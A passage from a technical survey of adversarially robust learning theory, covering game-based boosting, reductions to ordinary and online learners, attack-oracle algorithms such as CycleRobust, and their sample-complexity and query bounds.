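| 1 | 1 | four inputs above 600 |
| 1 | 0 | 501, 502, 503 and 504 |
| 3 | 0 | four inputs below 400 |

The threshold h_500 misclassifies four perturbations, all of one example, so its robust training error is 1/8. The threshold h_505 misclassifies only the input 500, but that input is a perturbation of three different examples, so h_505 has three errors on the inflated set and a robust training error of 3/8. ERM returns h_505 because it has fewer errors on the inflated set. In the family of examples that Ahmadi and colleagues construct, the robust error of ERM is k − 1 times the best possible.

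### A game between learner and adversary

Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, avoid this problem by treating robust learning as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture of classifiers from H, and the adversary chooses a probability distribution over perturbations for each example. The learner's loss is the average probability of a wrong label.

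The algorithm plays the game for T rounds. It gives every perturbation z of every example (x_i, y_i) a weight w_i(z), which starts at 1. Each round has three steps.

1. Divide the weights of each example by their sum, which gives the adversary's distribution P_i(z) = w_i(z) / Σ w_i(z′), where the sum runs over all z′ in U(x_i).
2. Call ERM to find the classifier h_t in H with the smallest weighted error, (1/m) Σ_i Σ_z P_i(z) · 1[ h_t(z) ≠ y_i ].
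3. Multiply w_i(z) by 1 + η wherever h_t(z) ≠ y_i, and leave the other weights alone.

This update rule is an online learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. Here it chooses the perturbations, and ERM supplies the classifiers.

With η = 1, each mistake doubles a weight. The table shows three rounds on the eight examples, with the weighted errors summed rather than averaged over the examples.

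| Round | Share of weight on input 500 in each of the three examples | Error of h_505 | Error of h_500 | ERM returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1 | h_505 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1.2 | 1 | h_500 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1.2 | 1 | h_500 |

In the second round, h_500 misclassifies all four perturbations of one example. Their weights all double, so each keeps its 1/4 share and the example counts no more than before. The majority vote of the three classifiers equals h_500, which has the lowest robust error of any threshold on these data.

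### The regret bound

The regret bound compares the adversary's play with the best fixed perturbation in hindsight. Take a single example. Let F_t be the weighted error of h_t on it, and let L be the number of rounds in which h_t misclassified the perturbation that was wrong most often. The total weight of the example's perturbations starts at k or less, and round t multiplies it by 1 + ηF_t. At the end it is at least (1 + η)^L, the weight of that one perturbation. Therefore

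(1 + η)^L ≤ k · (1 + ηF_1) ⋯ (1 + ηF_T) ≤ k · e^(η ΣF_t).

Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η² and L ≤ T, gives

L ≤ ΣF_t + ηT + (ln k)/η.

With η = √(ln k / T), the last two terms add up to 2√(T ln k).

The weighted error that ERM achieves in any round is at most the smallest robust training error in H. The classifier with that robust error is right on all the perturbations of its other examples, so no weighting can make it do worse. Averaging over examples and rounds therefore gives

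average over i of max over z in U(x_i) of (share of h_1, …, h_T wrong at z) ≤ smallest robust training error + 2√(ln k / T).

To come within ε, the learner needs T = 4 ln k / ε² calls. For the eight examples and ε = 0.1, that is 555 calls with η about 0.05. The weights change more slowly at this η, so ERM returns h_505 for nine rounds before it switches to h_500.

Feige and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds also grows with the number of training examples. Ahmadi and colleagues restate the bound divided by the number of examples, which removes this factor.

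### From a mixture to a single classifier

The bound applies to a mixture, where the adversary picks a perturbation and the learner then draws one of the T classifiers at random. A single classifier must instead be right on every perturbation. The majority vote is a single classifier, but its robust error can be up to twice the average share of wrong votes, as with bagging.

Feige and colleagues proved that the mixture generalizes to new examples when H is finite, with a sample size of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴. Ahmadi and colleagues extended the analysis to infinite classes of VC dimension d and to the majority vote. With 32 ln k / ε² calls to ERM and

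m = O( (d (ln k)²/ε⁴) · ln(ln k / ε²) + log(1/δ)/ε² )

examples, the vote has robust error at most 2R* + ε, where R* is the smallest robust error in H.

If R* is 25%, this guarantee is no better than guessing between two labels. Binomial bagging with a learned threshold avoids the factor of two, but it calls RERM, which is much harder to compute than ERM in the agnostic setting.

The game suits attacks with a short list of perturbations. Ahmadi and colleagues apply it to patch attacks, in which the adversary covers part of an image with a printed patch of any design. Patch-Cleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, reduces these designs to a manageable list by masking parts of the image. It needs a classifier that labels the image correctly under every pair of masks, because some mask then covers the patch. With 36 mask positions, there are 630 pairs, and the bound is about 21,000 ERM calls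 at ε = 0.1. For arbitrary changes of up to 8 in each pixel value of a CIFAR-sized image, the bound is about 28 million calls, but storing a weight for each of the 10^3,780 perturbations is impossible, which is a bigger problem than the number of calls.

### Robustness for every group of inputs

A classifier can have a low average robust error but a high error on one part of the data. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system has a robust error of 1% over all the frames of a video. If the errors are all in consecutive frames, the vision system fails for that whole stretch of road.

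They therefore divide the inputs into groups and compare the learner with

min over h in H of max over groups G of E[ robust loss of h | x in G ],

which is the best worst-group robust error in H. The algorithm adds a second layer of reweighting around the game. The inner layer shifts weight towards perturbations that the classifiers get wrong, and the outer layer shifts it towards groups with a high robust error. The basic result is a random choice of classifier with a low expected robust error on every group, and a further step turns this into a deterministic classifier.

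The resulting classifier can label a test input without being given its group. This matters when the groups are protected demographic categories, or when they are the objects the classifier has to recognize, such as stop signs. In exchange, the error bound for each group is weaker than the bounds for ordinary multi-group learning.

### From any ordinary learner to a robust one

ERM must find the exact minimum for any weighted set. An ordinary PAC learner has a weaker guarantee. If some member of H fits the data perfectly, it returns a classifier with a small error on the distribution that generated its examples. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) showed that this guarantee is enough for robust learning in the realizable setting. The reduction uses the learner as a black box. It requires only that the classifiers the learner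 can return, which need not belong to H, form a class of finite VC dimension d, with dual dimension d*.

The reduction first builds a substitute for RERM. Given a small set of training examples, this inner procedure works as follows.

1. List all the perturbations of these examples and give them equal weights.
2. Draw a batch at random according to the weights and pass it to the ordinary learner. Repeat until the learner returns a classifier with weighted error at most 1/3.
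3. Lower the weights of the perturbations that this classifier gets right, and return to step 2. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the length of the list.
4. Keep a random selection of the classifiers, of order d* in number, whose majority vote is right at every perturbation.

Running this on the whole training sample would give zero robust training error but would not guarantee low robust error on new examples. The 2019 compression argument requires a short list of original training examples that determines the final vote. But the ordinary learner trains on perturbations drawn by the procedure, and these cannot be recovered from the original examples alone.

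The solution is to use the 2019 boosting learner as an outer layer, replacing RERM with the inner procedure. In each round, the outer layer draws perturbations and runs the inner procedure on the original training examples they came from, so each predictor in the vote depends on the sample only through original examples.

Each layer takes a number of rounds of order log m + log k, so the number of calls to the ordinary learner is

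O( (log m + log k)² + log(1/δ) ).

The sample size is of order d·d*²·log² d*/ε, up to a further logarithmic factor, and does not depend on k. Montasser and colleagues compare this with an earlier reduction, implicit in work by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, which they say makes on the order of k log² k training calls. This is the earlier method's sample size times log k, so it appears to include the factor that averaging removes from the bound of Feige and colleagues.

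The constants in the new reduction are still large. The number of rounds in the proof is 112 times the natural logarithm of the list's length. With 50,000 CIFAR images and r = 8, that is almost a million rounds in each layer, or about 10^12 calls.

Bagging improves this reduction, as Montasser points out for earlier reductions in general. It can replace the outer layer, since the inner procedure does what RERM does. By the dimension bounds in the 2020 paper, the inner votes have VC dimension of order d·d*·log d* and dual dimension of order d*·log d*. Leaving out the terms in δ, bagging then needs about d·d*·log d*/ε examples and

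d*·log d* · (log m + log k)

calls to the ordinary learner. The dependence on k falls from log² k to log k, which is an improvement when d* is small compared with log k.

Running time and memory still grow in proportion to k if the algorithm lists every perturbation. Montasser and colleagues describe a way to avoid this for the 2020 reduction. It requires a procedure that samples a perturbation z from U(x) with probability proportional to e^(E(z)), where E counts earlier votes, and that computes the normalizing constant. For neural networks, sampling exactly from such a distribution may be about as hard as finding the worst perturbation.

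### Why the number of calls must grow with log k

Montasser and colleagues also proved that no reduction can avoid the logarithm of k for every ordinary learner. They construct a perturbation map with k perturbations per example for which any reduction, however clever, meets some class and some ordinary learner that require at least

log k / log(2/ε)

calls. The classifiers this learner can return have VC dimension 1, so the difficulty does not come from a rich class.

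For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives three. The inputs are divided into a huge number of groups, each containing a million points. A starting labelling gives every point in a group the same label, and the target flips the labels of a random 1% of each group. Swapping the flipped points between groups with opposite starting labels then produces perturbation sets in which every point has the same true label.

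The ordinary learner has a list of classifiers that gradually approach the target. In each group, h_1 is the starting labelling and is wrong at 10,000 points. h_2 corrects a random 99% of these errors, leaving 100, and h_3 is wrong at only one point. The target is last on the list. Given any distribution, the learner returns the first classifier on the list whose error is at most 2%, so it is a valid ordinary learner.

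To obtain a better classifier, the reduction must construct a distribution on which the earlier ones have errors above 2%. Suppose it already has h_1 and the set of all points where h_1 is wrong. Only 1% of these points are also errors of h_2, and the reduction cannot determine which. On any distribution it constructs from groups outside its training data, h_2 therefore has an expected error of at most 1%. By Markov's inequality, the error is at most 2% with probability at least 1/2, and the learner then returns nothing later on the list than h_2. The same argument applies to each step, so with positive probability three calls return nothing later than h_3. This is enough to prove that a bad choice of class exists.

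A single misclassified point in a million barely changes ordinary error, but it is enough for an adversary to exploit. Each unseen pair of groups contains points that have different target labels but that none of the returned classifiers distinguishes. The reduction can only guess their labels, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4.

The theorem assumes that the training sample contains at most k⁹/8 examples, or about 10^53 with a million perturbations, because a larger sample could reveal most of the perturbation sets. More importantly, the theorem covers only learners that may leave a small error on their input. In the realizable setting, exact ERM on the complete inflated set reaches zero robust training error in one call.

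### How many calls to RERM a robust learner needs

A single call to RERM gives a learner the smallest robust training error, and any further calls only make that robustness generalize. The 2019 boosting learner needed on the order of m^d calls, which is about 10^47 for d = 10 and m = 50,000. Bagging needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls in the realizable setting, and Montasser's agnostic version needs about log m times as many.

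In ordinary learning, three calls to ERM are enough. Montasser cites work from 2024 and 2026 by Aden-Ali, Rawal and their colleagues, who showed that a majority vote of three independently trained minimizers reaches the optimal sample size. He proved that nothing similar holds for robust learning. For every VC dimension d and every sample size m, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 for which d* − 1 calls to RERM can fail, meaning that on some realizable distribution the robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the returned classifiers, provided it has access to the class only through RERM.

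The case d = 1 shows how the proof works. Here d* = 3, so two calls must fail. The class consists of K classifiers f_1, …, f_K, and the inputs fall into N blocks. For each label y, each block contains one point that all K classifiers label y and, for each i, one point that all of them except f_i label y. A separate random shuffle in each block hides which point is which.

To generate an example, the distribution draws a block, a label y and a random set A of classifiers. The set A never contains the target and contains each other classifier with probability 2,999/3,000. The adversary can choose the block's point where every classifier predicts y, or any point in the block where exactly one classifier predicts a different label and that classifier is in A. A classifier therefore makes a robust error on the example exactly when it is in A, so the target has zero robust error.

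A classifier other than the target avoids all m sets with probability 1/3,000^m, but K is so large that about 3,000 classifiers are expected to do so, and all of them have zero robust training error. Nothing in the sample distinguishes the target from these others, so two calls to RERM return the target with probability below 1/1,000.

We call the two returned classifiers f_a and f_b. Every block contains a point u where only f_a predicts a label other than 1, and a point v where only f_b predicts a label other than 0.

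| Point | f_a | f_b | All other classifiers, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The target gives u and v opposite labels, but f_a takes the same value on both points, and so does f_b. The learner may be able to identify the pair, but in a block outside its training sample it does not know which point is u and which is v. Montasser calls this missing information the orientation.

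At test time, the adversary can almost always choose u if the new example has label 1 and v if it has label 0. The four combinations of label and orientation are equally likely. Exactly two of them produce an error, whatever labels the learner has given to the two points, so the robust error is close to 1/2.

Many classifiers fit the sample equally well, so RERM could in principle leak the orientation through the one it chooses. But two answers from a list of K classifiers can carry only limited information. Montasser uses so many blocks that this information, spread over all the unseen blocks, barely changes the odds in any one of them. After all such corrections, the expected robust error is still above 0.49.

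A third classifier removes the difficulty because it gives label 1 to u and label 0 to v, which reveals the orientation. The majority vote of any three different members of this class has zero robust error, because at most one member disagrees at any point. For general d, up to B = 2^d − 1 classifiers may disagree at a point. The learner can split 2B returned classifiers into two sets of size B and construct the same kind of pair, but the majority vote of 2B + 1 = d* different classifiers is always correct. For d = 10, the theorem shows that 2,046 calls are not enough, while ordinary learning needs only three.

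More training data do not help in this theorem because the class grows with the sample size. For d = 1, the number of classifiers is 3,000^(m+1), and the largest perturbation sets contain about as many points. For any one of these classes, a large enough sample would let one call to RERM succeed, as it does whenever the perturbation sets have a bounded size. With r = 8, a CIFAR-sized image has enough perturbations for the d = 1 construction only when there are at most about 1,000 training examples.

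The theorem also does not imply that every class requires d* calls. For halfspaces on CIFAR images, d* = d = 3,073, so bagging would call RERM a few thousand times or more. But if U(x) is a ball of fixed radius, one call is enough because uniform convergence holds for halfspaces. For networks with threshold activations, the polynomial bound on d* avoids the exponential worst case but is still too large to be practical, because the VC dimension of a large network already far exceeds the number of networks anyone could feasibly train adversarially.

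## Robust learning with an online learner and a perfect attack oracle

The reductions to ordinary learners require the map U to be known, because they list the perturbations of each training example or sample from them. Developers often want robustness to changes they cannot write down, such as every alteration of a photograph that a person would not notice, and a norm ball is only a proxy for these. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked what a learner can achieve if it knows nothing about U and discovers perturbations only through attacks on its own classifiers.

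In the main model, the attacker is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y), and the oracle either returns a perturbation z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y or confirms that f predicts y everywhere in U(x). The learner may submit any classifier and any example, and the oracle always gives the same answer to a repeated query. A developer can cover several kinds of perturbation at once by building one oracle for each kind and calling them in turn, without changing the learner.

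The oracle is perfect because it can confirm that an example has no misclassified perturbations. A projected gradient attack can also find misclassified perturbations, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Whoever builds a perfect oracle must still program U into it, and a complete search is generally intractable even when U is simple. The model sets these obstacles aside by assuming that the learner has a perfect oracle, which leaves the question of how many examples and oracle calls the learner needs.

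The learner also needs an online learner to process the perturbations it receives. Reductions to ordinary learners sometimes need a number of calls that grows with log k, where k is the number of perturbations per example. Montasser and colleagues found in their 2020 paper that using an online learner removes k from the bounds, so U(x) may be infinite.

### CycleRobust

The simplest algorithm in the 2021 paper, CycleRobust, uses a conservative online learner, meaning one that changes its classifier only after a mistake.

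1. Let h be the classifier that the online learner uses before it has seen any data.
2. Take the training examples in order. For each (x_i, y_i), submit h and the example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle confirms that h is right on all of U(x_i), go on to the next example.
4. If the oracle returns a perturbation z, give (z, y_i) to the online learner, replace h with the updated classifier, and go on to the next example.
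5. At the end of the pass, return h if the pass was clean, meaning that it caused no updates. Otherwise begin another pass.

For the 1,024 thresholds, suppose the four training inputs are 200 and 683, with label 0, and 716 and 900, with label 1. The adversary can move each input by up to 16 steps, but the learner does not know this. The adversary can move 683 up to 699 and 716 down to 700, so h_700 is the only threshold that makes no robust error on the four examples.

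The online learner keeps every threshold that agrees with the perturbations returned so far and predicts by majority vote among them, with ties going to label 1. This vote is always a single threshold near the middle of the remaining ones, initially h_512. If several perturbations are misclassified, the oracle in this example returns the smallest.

| Pass | Example that fails | Perturbation returned | Remaining thresholds | New classifier |
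|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 667 | 668 to 1,024 | h_846 |
| 1 | 716 | 700 | 668 to 700 | h_684 |
| 2 | 683 | 684 | 685 to 700 | h_692 |
| 3 | 683 | 692 | 693 to 700 | h_696 |
| 4 | 683 | 696 | 697 to 700 | h_698 |
| 5 | 683 | 698 | 699 and 700 | h_699 |
| 6 | 683 | 699 | 700 | h_700 |

The oracle finds no successful attack in the seventh pass, so CycleRobust returns h_700 after seven updates and 28 oracle calls, without having to determine the radius.

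### Why it stops and why the result generalizes

Suppose some h* in H makes no robust error on the training examples. Each perturbation z that the oracle returns lies in U(x_i) for some example, so h*(z) = y_i. The online learner therefore makes a mistake on every input in a sequence that h* labels correctly. Its mistake bound limits the length of this sequence, regardless of which perturbations the oracle picks or how many are possible. With an optimal online learner, CycleRobust makes at most lit(H) updates.

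Every pass except the last contains at least one update, so there are at most lit(H) + 1 passes and m(lit(H) + 1) calls to the oracle. Montasser and colleagues give the number of calls as m·lit(H), which leaves out the final pass, which has no updates. That pass proves that the returned classifier has zero robust training error.

The bound on the sample size holds because a few examples determine the output. At most L = lit(H) examples cause updates. If we delete the others and run the algorithm again, it goes through the same classifiers, because the deleted examples caused no updates and the oracle repeats its answers. In the run above, the inputs 683 and 716 are enough to produce h_700. Putting back any of the deleted examples also leaves the output unchanged.

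Now divide the m examples into 2L groups of equal size before looking at them. The examples that cause updates lie in at most L of these groups. Some choice of L groups therefore yields the final classifier on its own, and the m/2 examples in the other groups act as a test that this classifier passes without a robust error. For any one choice of groups, a classifier with robust error above ε passes the test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m/2), which is at most e^(−εm/2). There are fewer than 4^L ways to choose the groups, so

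Pr[ R_U(ĥ) > ε ] ≤ 4^L · e^(−εm/2),

where ĥ is the output. The right side falls to δ when

m = (2/ε) · ( L ln 4 + ln(1/δ) ).

The sample complexity is therefore O((lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε). The compression argument for the 2019 boosting learner had to allow for up to m^k lists of k examples, which introduced a factor of log m. The argument using groups avoids this factor, but it is valid only because adding unused examples to the ones that matter does not change the output.

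For the 1,024 thresholds, L is 10, and about 3,400 examples guarantee a robust error of 1% with 95% confidence. CycleRobust then makes at most about 37,000 calls. In the direct argument for thresholds, 369 examples were enough, but the learner there knew the radius.

The 2020 paper gave a learner for this model that needs on the order of lit(H)·log(lit(H)/δ)/ε examples and the same number of oracle calls. CycleRobust removes the logarithm from the number of examples, but its bound on oracle calls is larger, of order lit(H)²/ε for fixed δ, because it returns to every example on every pass.

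### A sample size without the Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension, lit(H), can be far larger than the VC dimension, so a sample-size bound that depends on lit(H) may be much larger than the number of examples needed. Montasser and colleagues removed this dependence with a more elaborate algorithm called RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries).

RLUA adapts the 2019 boosting learner, which needs to know U for two steps: calling RERM on small subsets of the training examples, and replacing the infinite set of all perturbations with a finite list. CycleRobust can replace RERM in the realizable setting because its output has zero robust error on whatever examples it receives. To build the list, the learner chooses oracle queries whose answers reveal perturbations.

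Suppose the pool of trained classifiers consists of h_690 and h_710, and the training example is the input 700 with label 1, whose perturbations run from 684 to 716. The learner starts with only the input 700, to which h_690 gives label 1 and h_710 gives label 0. It submits a new classifier that gives label 1 exactly to the inputs with this pattern of votes, which are 690 to 709. The oracle must return a perturbation with a different pattern, such as 684, where both thresholds give label 0. The learner extends its classifier to give label 1 to that pattern too, and the oracle returns a perturbation such as 710, where both thresholds give label 1. The next classifier gives label 1 everywhere, so the oracle confirms it. The learner now has one perturbation for every pattern of votes, which is all it needs for boosting.

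The sample size of the final version is of order

d·d*²·log² d*/ε,

up to further logarithmic factors and a term in δ. It does not depend on lit(H). The number of calls, however, is about

2^(O(d²·d*²·log² d*)) · lit(H),

because the algorithm runs CycleRobust on every subset of a certain size and must draw out every pattern of votes. For a class with d = d* = 10, the product d²·d*² is already 10,000. The trick with the patterns also demands more of the oracle. CycleRobust submits only the online learner's own classifiers, whereas RLUA submits artificial ones that an attack designed for a particular kind of model may not accept.

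The exponential number of calls stood until 2026. Montasser notes in the bagging preprint that bagging reduces it to a polynomial in d and d* times lit(H). A rough calculation shows where this comes from. The 2021 paper uses an online learner by Hanneke and colleagues whose classifiers are majority votes of about d* members of H. As with the votes in the 2020 reduction, and leaving out the terms in δ, bagging such classifiers takes about d·d*·log d*/ε examples and d*·log d* runs of CycleRobust, each of which makes on the order of m·lit(H) calls. The total is about

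d · (d* log d*)² · lit(H)/ε.

Bagging no longer needs the list of perturbations, so the artificial classifiers are unnecessary too. If the online learner returns members of H, as it does for thresholds, the number of examples falls further, to order d/ε.

In 2021, Montasser and colleagues asked for a bound of this kind and for a stronger one that is polynomial in d alone. The 2026 lower bound on calls to RERM implies that a learner achieving the stronger bound would have to do more than combine the results of RERM.

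### When no classifier is perfectly robust

CycleRobust assumes that H contains a classifier with zero robust error. If there is none, the oracle may return perturbations that no member of H labels correctly, so the mistake bound no longer applies and the algorithm may never complete a clean pass. For the agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues use the weighted majority algorithm, which lowers a classifier's weight after a mistake but never discards it.

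Every member of a finite class of N classifiers starts with weight 1. At each training example, the learner submits the weighted majority vote to the oracle. If the oracle returns a perturbation z, the learner multiplies the weight of every member that is wrong at z by a constant η below 1.

To bound the number M of examples on which the vote fails, consider the total weight. At least half of it belongs to members that are wrong at z, so each failure multiplies the total by at most (1 + η)/2. The best member can lose weight only at examples on which it makes a robust error itself. If it makes s robust errors, its final weight is at least η^s. Hence

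η^s ≤ N · ((1 + η)/2)^M.

Write u = 1 − η, with u at most 1/2. Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2(1 + u)·s + (2/u)·ln N,

and u = √(ln N/m) makes this at most 2s + 4√(m ln N) once m is at least 4 ln N. Dividing by m, the learner's rate of failure is at most twice the best robust training error plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The factor of two comes from the majority vote, as it does in bagging.

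For an infinite class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the algorithm weighs a finite set of simulated online learners instead. Each of them follows the optimal online learner but reverses its prediction in up to lit(H) rounds, chosen in advance, and one of them agrees with the best member of H on every perturbation that the oracle returns. The learner finally picks one of its successive votes at random. With a sample of order

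( lit(H)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²,

the robust error, averaged over this random choice, is at most 2R* + ε, where R* is the smallest robust error in H. If R* is 3.1%, as for the thresholds with equally likely inputs, the guarantee is 6.2% plus ε. Montasser and colleagues count about m² calls to the oracle because they restart the algorithm for every vote. A single run that stores its votes needs only one call per example.

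The learner can also remove the factor of two by running CycleRobust on all 2^m subsets of the sample to find the largest one on which a clean pass is possible, then training on that subset. This result is purely theoretical, since a sample of 100 examples already has about 10^30 subsets. Bagging does not avoid this search, because Montasser's agnostic algorithm also starts by finding the largest such subset.

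### Why the Littlestone dimension must be finite

A learner that knows the perturbation map U can learn thresholds on the real line from ln(2/δ)/ε examples, but a learner with only a perfect attack oracle cannot do so with any finite number of queries. The proof uses a perturbation map that depends on an unknown threshold, which the learner must find to be robust.

Another case with the same 1,024 thresholds has two equally likely examples, the input 1 with label 0 and the input 1,024 with label 1. The adversary's options depend on a secret number t from 2 to 1,024. It can replace the input 1 with any input below t, and the input 1,024 with t or any input above it. The threshold h_t then has zero robust error. Any classifier that disagrees with h_t at even one of the 1,024 points makes a robust error on at least one of the two examples, so its robust error is at least 1/2.

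Even a learner that knows the data distribution completely can get information about t only from the oracle. Suppose the learner submits a classifier with the example 1, and let z be the smallest input that this classifier labels 1. The oracle always returns the smallest misclassified perturbation of the input 1, so it returns z if t is greater than z and confirms the classifier otherwise. The learner therefore finds out only whether t is greater than z. For the example 1,024, the oracle returns the largest misclassified perturbation, and the learner again finds out only the result of one comparison with t. After q queries, the learner can distinguish at most 2^q possible maps. There are 1,023 of them, so it needs ten queries, the Littlestone dimension of the class.

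Montasser and colleagues prove that for any class containing k thresholds, a learner needs at least ½·log₂(k − 1) queries. For a deterministic learner, the counting argument gives log₂(k − 1). A class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily many thresholds, so no fixed number of queries is enough. Together with CycleRobust, this shows that a class is robustly learnable from a perfect attack oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

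The lower bound is much weaker for other classes. A Littlestone dimension of lit(H) guarantees a chain of only about log₂ lit(H) thresholds, so the general lower bound on the number of queries is only of order log log lit(H). For lit(H) = 1,024, this bound is less than two queries, while CycleRobust may make more than a thousand updates. Montasser and colleagues left open which quantity determines the number of queries needed.

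The maps in the proof are also unusual in that they stretch each input exactly as far as the hidden threshold. A little knowledge about U can defeat the construction. If the learner knows that the adversary can move every input on the real line the same distance in either direction, it can place its threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive training example. Whatever the radius, this threshold makes no robust error on the sample if any threshold makes none, and the learner needs no queries. Montasser and colleagues ask whether general assumptions about U could improve their guarantees, and this assumption does so for thresholds.

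### Halfspaces with a margin

Halfspaces contain thresholds on the real line, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite and the general guarantee for CycleRobust does not apply. A margin solves this problem. The proof for CycleRobust requires only that the online learner be conservative and make at most M mistakes on the perturbations it receives. If M is finite for the given data, it can replace lit(H) in every bound.

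The Perceptron is a conservative online learner for halfspaces through the origin. With labels −1 and +1, it starts with w = 0 and predicts the sign of w·z. After a mistake on (z, y), it changes w to w + yz. Suppose every perturbation z of every example has length at most R, and some unit vector w* satisfies y(w*·z) ≥ γ > 0 for all of them, where y is the example's label. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the Perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

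- Each mistake raises w·w* by y(w*·z), which is at least γ. After M mistakes, w·w* is at least Mγ.
- Each mistake raises the squared length of w by 2y(w·z) + ‖z‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the prediction was wrong, so the increase is at most R². After M mistakes, the length of w is at most R√M.
- Since w* has length 1, w·w* is at most the length of w. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, and M ≤ (R/γ)².

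With the Perceptron, CycleRobust needs (2/ε)·((R/γ)² ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) examples, whatever the dimension of the input space.

The margin γ must hold for the perturbed inputs as well as the original ones. Suppose the original inputs have length at most 1 and margin 0.2, and the adversary can move each one up to 0.1 in any direction. The perturbed inputs then have length at most 1.1 and margin at least 0.1, so the learner makes at most 121 updates, compared with 25 without an adversary. About 34,000 examples then guarantee a robust error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the adversary can move inputs by 0.15, the margin falls to 0.05 and the bound rises to 529 updates. The bound grows without limit as this distance approaches 0.2.

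A perfect oracle is also easy to build for halfspaces, because a formula gives the worst perturbation of an input to a linear classifier when each coordinate may change by up to r. In the earlier example with w = (3, −2, 1), x = (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) and label +1, the oracle for r = 0.4 returns z = (0.1, 0.2, 0). Since w·z = −0.1, the classifier mislabels z, and the Perceptron adds z to w to get (3.1, −1.8, 1).

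Halfspaces can also be learned by assuming limited numerical precision instead of a margin. Montasser and colleagues point to earlier work that does this with the ellipsoid method and a perfect attack oracle, where the number of oracle calls depends on the precision. The method also needs a procedure that finds a hyperplane separating a given point from U(x).

### An oracle for the exact definition

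A perfect attack oracle is of little use under the exact-in-the-ball definition, because it compares f(z) with the original label y rather than the true label of z. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a local equivalence oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a training input, and the oracle confirms that the classifier agrees with the target everywhere within distance λ of the input or returns a point in that region where they differ. With only two labels, the learner can also infer that point's true label, which is the one the classifier did not predict.

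The earlier impossibility result for two classifiers, one that copies the first bit of a string and one that copies the second, does not hold with this oracle. If λ is at least 1, a single query can tell them apart, because flipping one bit gives a string on which they disagree.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the oracle's radius λ is smaller than the adversary's, distribution-free robust learning is impossible for a wide variety of classes, regardless of the sample size. If the radii are equal, they obtain learners with zero robust training error and use online mistake bounds to limit the number of queries. For halfspaces over real vectors, their query bounds require an adversary of limited precision, since the Littlestone dimension is otherwise infinite.

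They also analyzed a weaker aid that lets the learner ask only for the labels of individual points near its training examples. For conjunctions, which label an input 1 when certain bits all have required values, the total number of examples and questions must still grow exponentially with the adversary's radius, even when all inputs are equally likely. The learner has to guess where its classifier is wrong because it has no equivalence oracle to find such a point.

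### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training also accesses U only through an attack. It is the practical method most similar to CycleRobust, since both attack the current classifier on each training example and use the result to change it.

| | CycleRobust | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from past attacks | The online learner's state, which reflects every successful attack | The current weights |
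| Updates | Only after a successful attack | On every batch |
| Attack required | Perfect | Any, usually PGD |
| Class required | Finite mistake bound and a member with zero robust error | Any model with useful gradients |
| Robust training error | Zero | No guarantee, though often low in practice |
| Robust error on new data | At most ε with probability 1 − δ | No general guarantee |
| Training examples | O((lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε) | No general bound |
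| Attacks | At most m(lit(H) + 1) | m in each pass, with no fixed number of passes |
| Neural networks | No practical version | Standard method |

The linear example shows how the updates differ. With r = 0.3 instead of 0.4, the worst-case margin is 0.5, so the oracle confirms the classifier and the Perceptron does not change w. Adversarial training with the logistic loss still changes every weight, because the loss on the attacked input is not zero. These extra updates may widen the margin, which can be useful, but they also make every example influence the final weights, so the argument that a few examples determine the output does not apply.

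Storing every successful attack is not enough to give adversarial training the same guarantee. An online learner could store all the perturbations it has received and always return the smallest threshold that agrees with them. On the four training examples above, this learner needs 34 updates instead of seven, because from the second pass onwards it moves from h_668 to h_700 one step at a time. With larger perturbation sets it could need as many as 1,023 updates, and on the real line there is no limit. The majority vote does better because it chooses each classifier so that a mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining thresholds. Storing past attacks is not always necessary either, since the Perceptron stores only its weights and still has a mistake bound.

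Adversarial training therefore lacks a mistake bound. A gradient step on one attacked image may undo what the network learned from another, and no theorem limits how often this can happen for a deep network. In 2021 Montasser and colleagues wrote that nobody had proved that adversarial training yields robustness on new examples, even against the attack used in training. Uniform convergence can provide such a guarantee for some classes, such as halfspaces, but only if training reaches low robust error, not just low error against PGD.

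CycleRobust is impractical for training neural networks. Networks with real-valued weights can represent thresholds on the real line, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the dimension finite but still enormous. A network with 79 million 32-bit weights can take at most 2^(2.5 billion) forms, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 2.5 billion. If the dimension were that large, the formula above would require about 70 billion images to guarantee a robust error of 10%. No computer could calculate the majority vote over all these networks, and the oracle would have to search U(x) completely for each network that the learner submits.

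The 2021 paper reports no experiments, and Montasser and colleagues describe their methods as "perhaps not easily implementable" at that stage. Montasser's 2023 thesis devotes a chapter to unknown perturbations but reports experiments only in chapters on two other topics. It is unclear whether anyone has tested CycleRobust or RLUA since. Linear classifiers would be a good first test because the exact attack takes one line of code. An experiment could compare the Perceptron version of CycleRobust with adversarial training of the same linear model, counting the updates and attacks each needs to reach a given robust error on new data.

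## Imperfect attackers, verifiers and attacks that continue after deployment

CycleRobust works only if its attack oracle never overlooks a misclassified perturbation. Gradient attacks do overlook them, even in a network with one input and two hidden units. Suppose the margin of the correct label is

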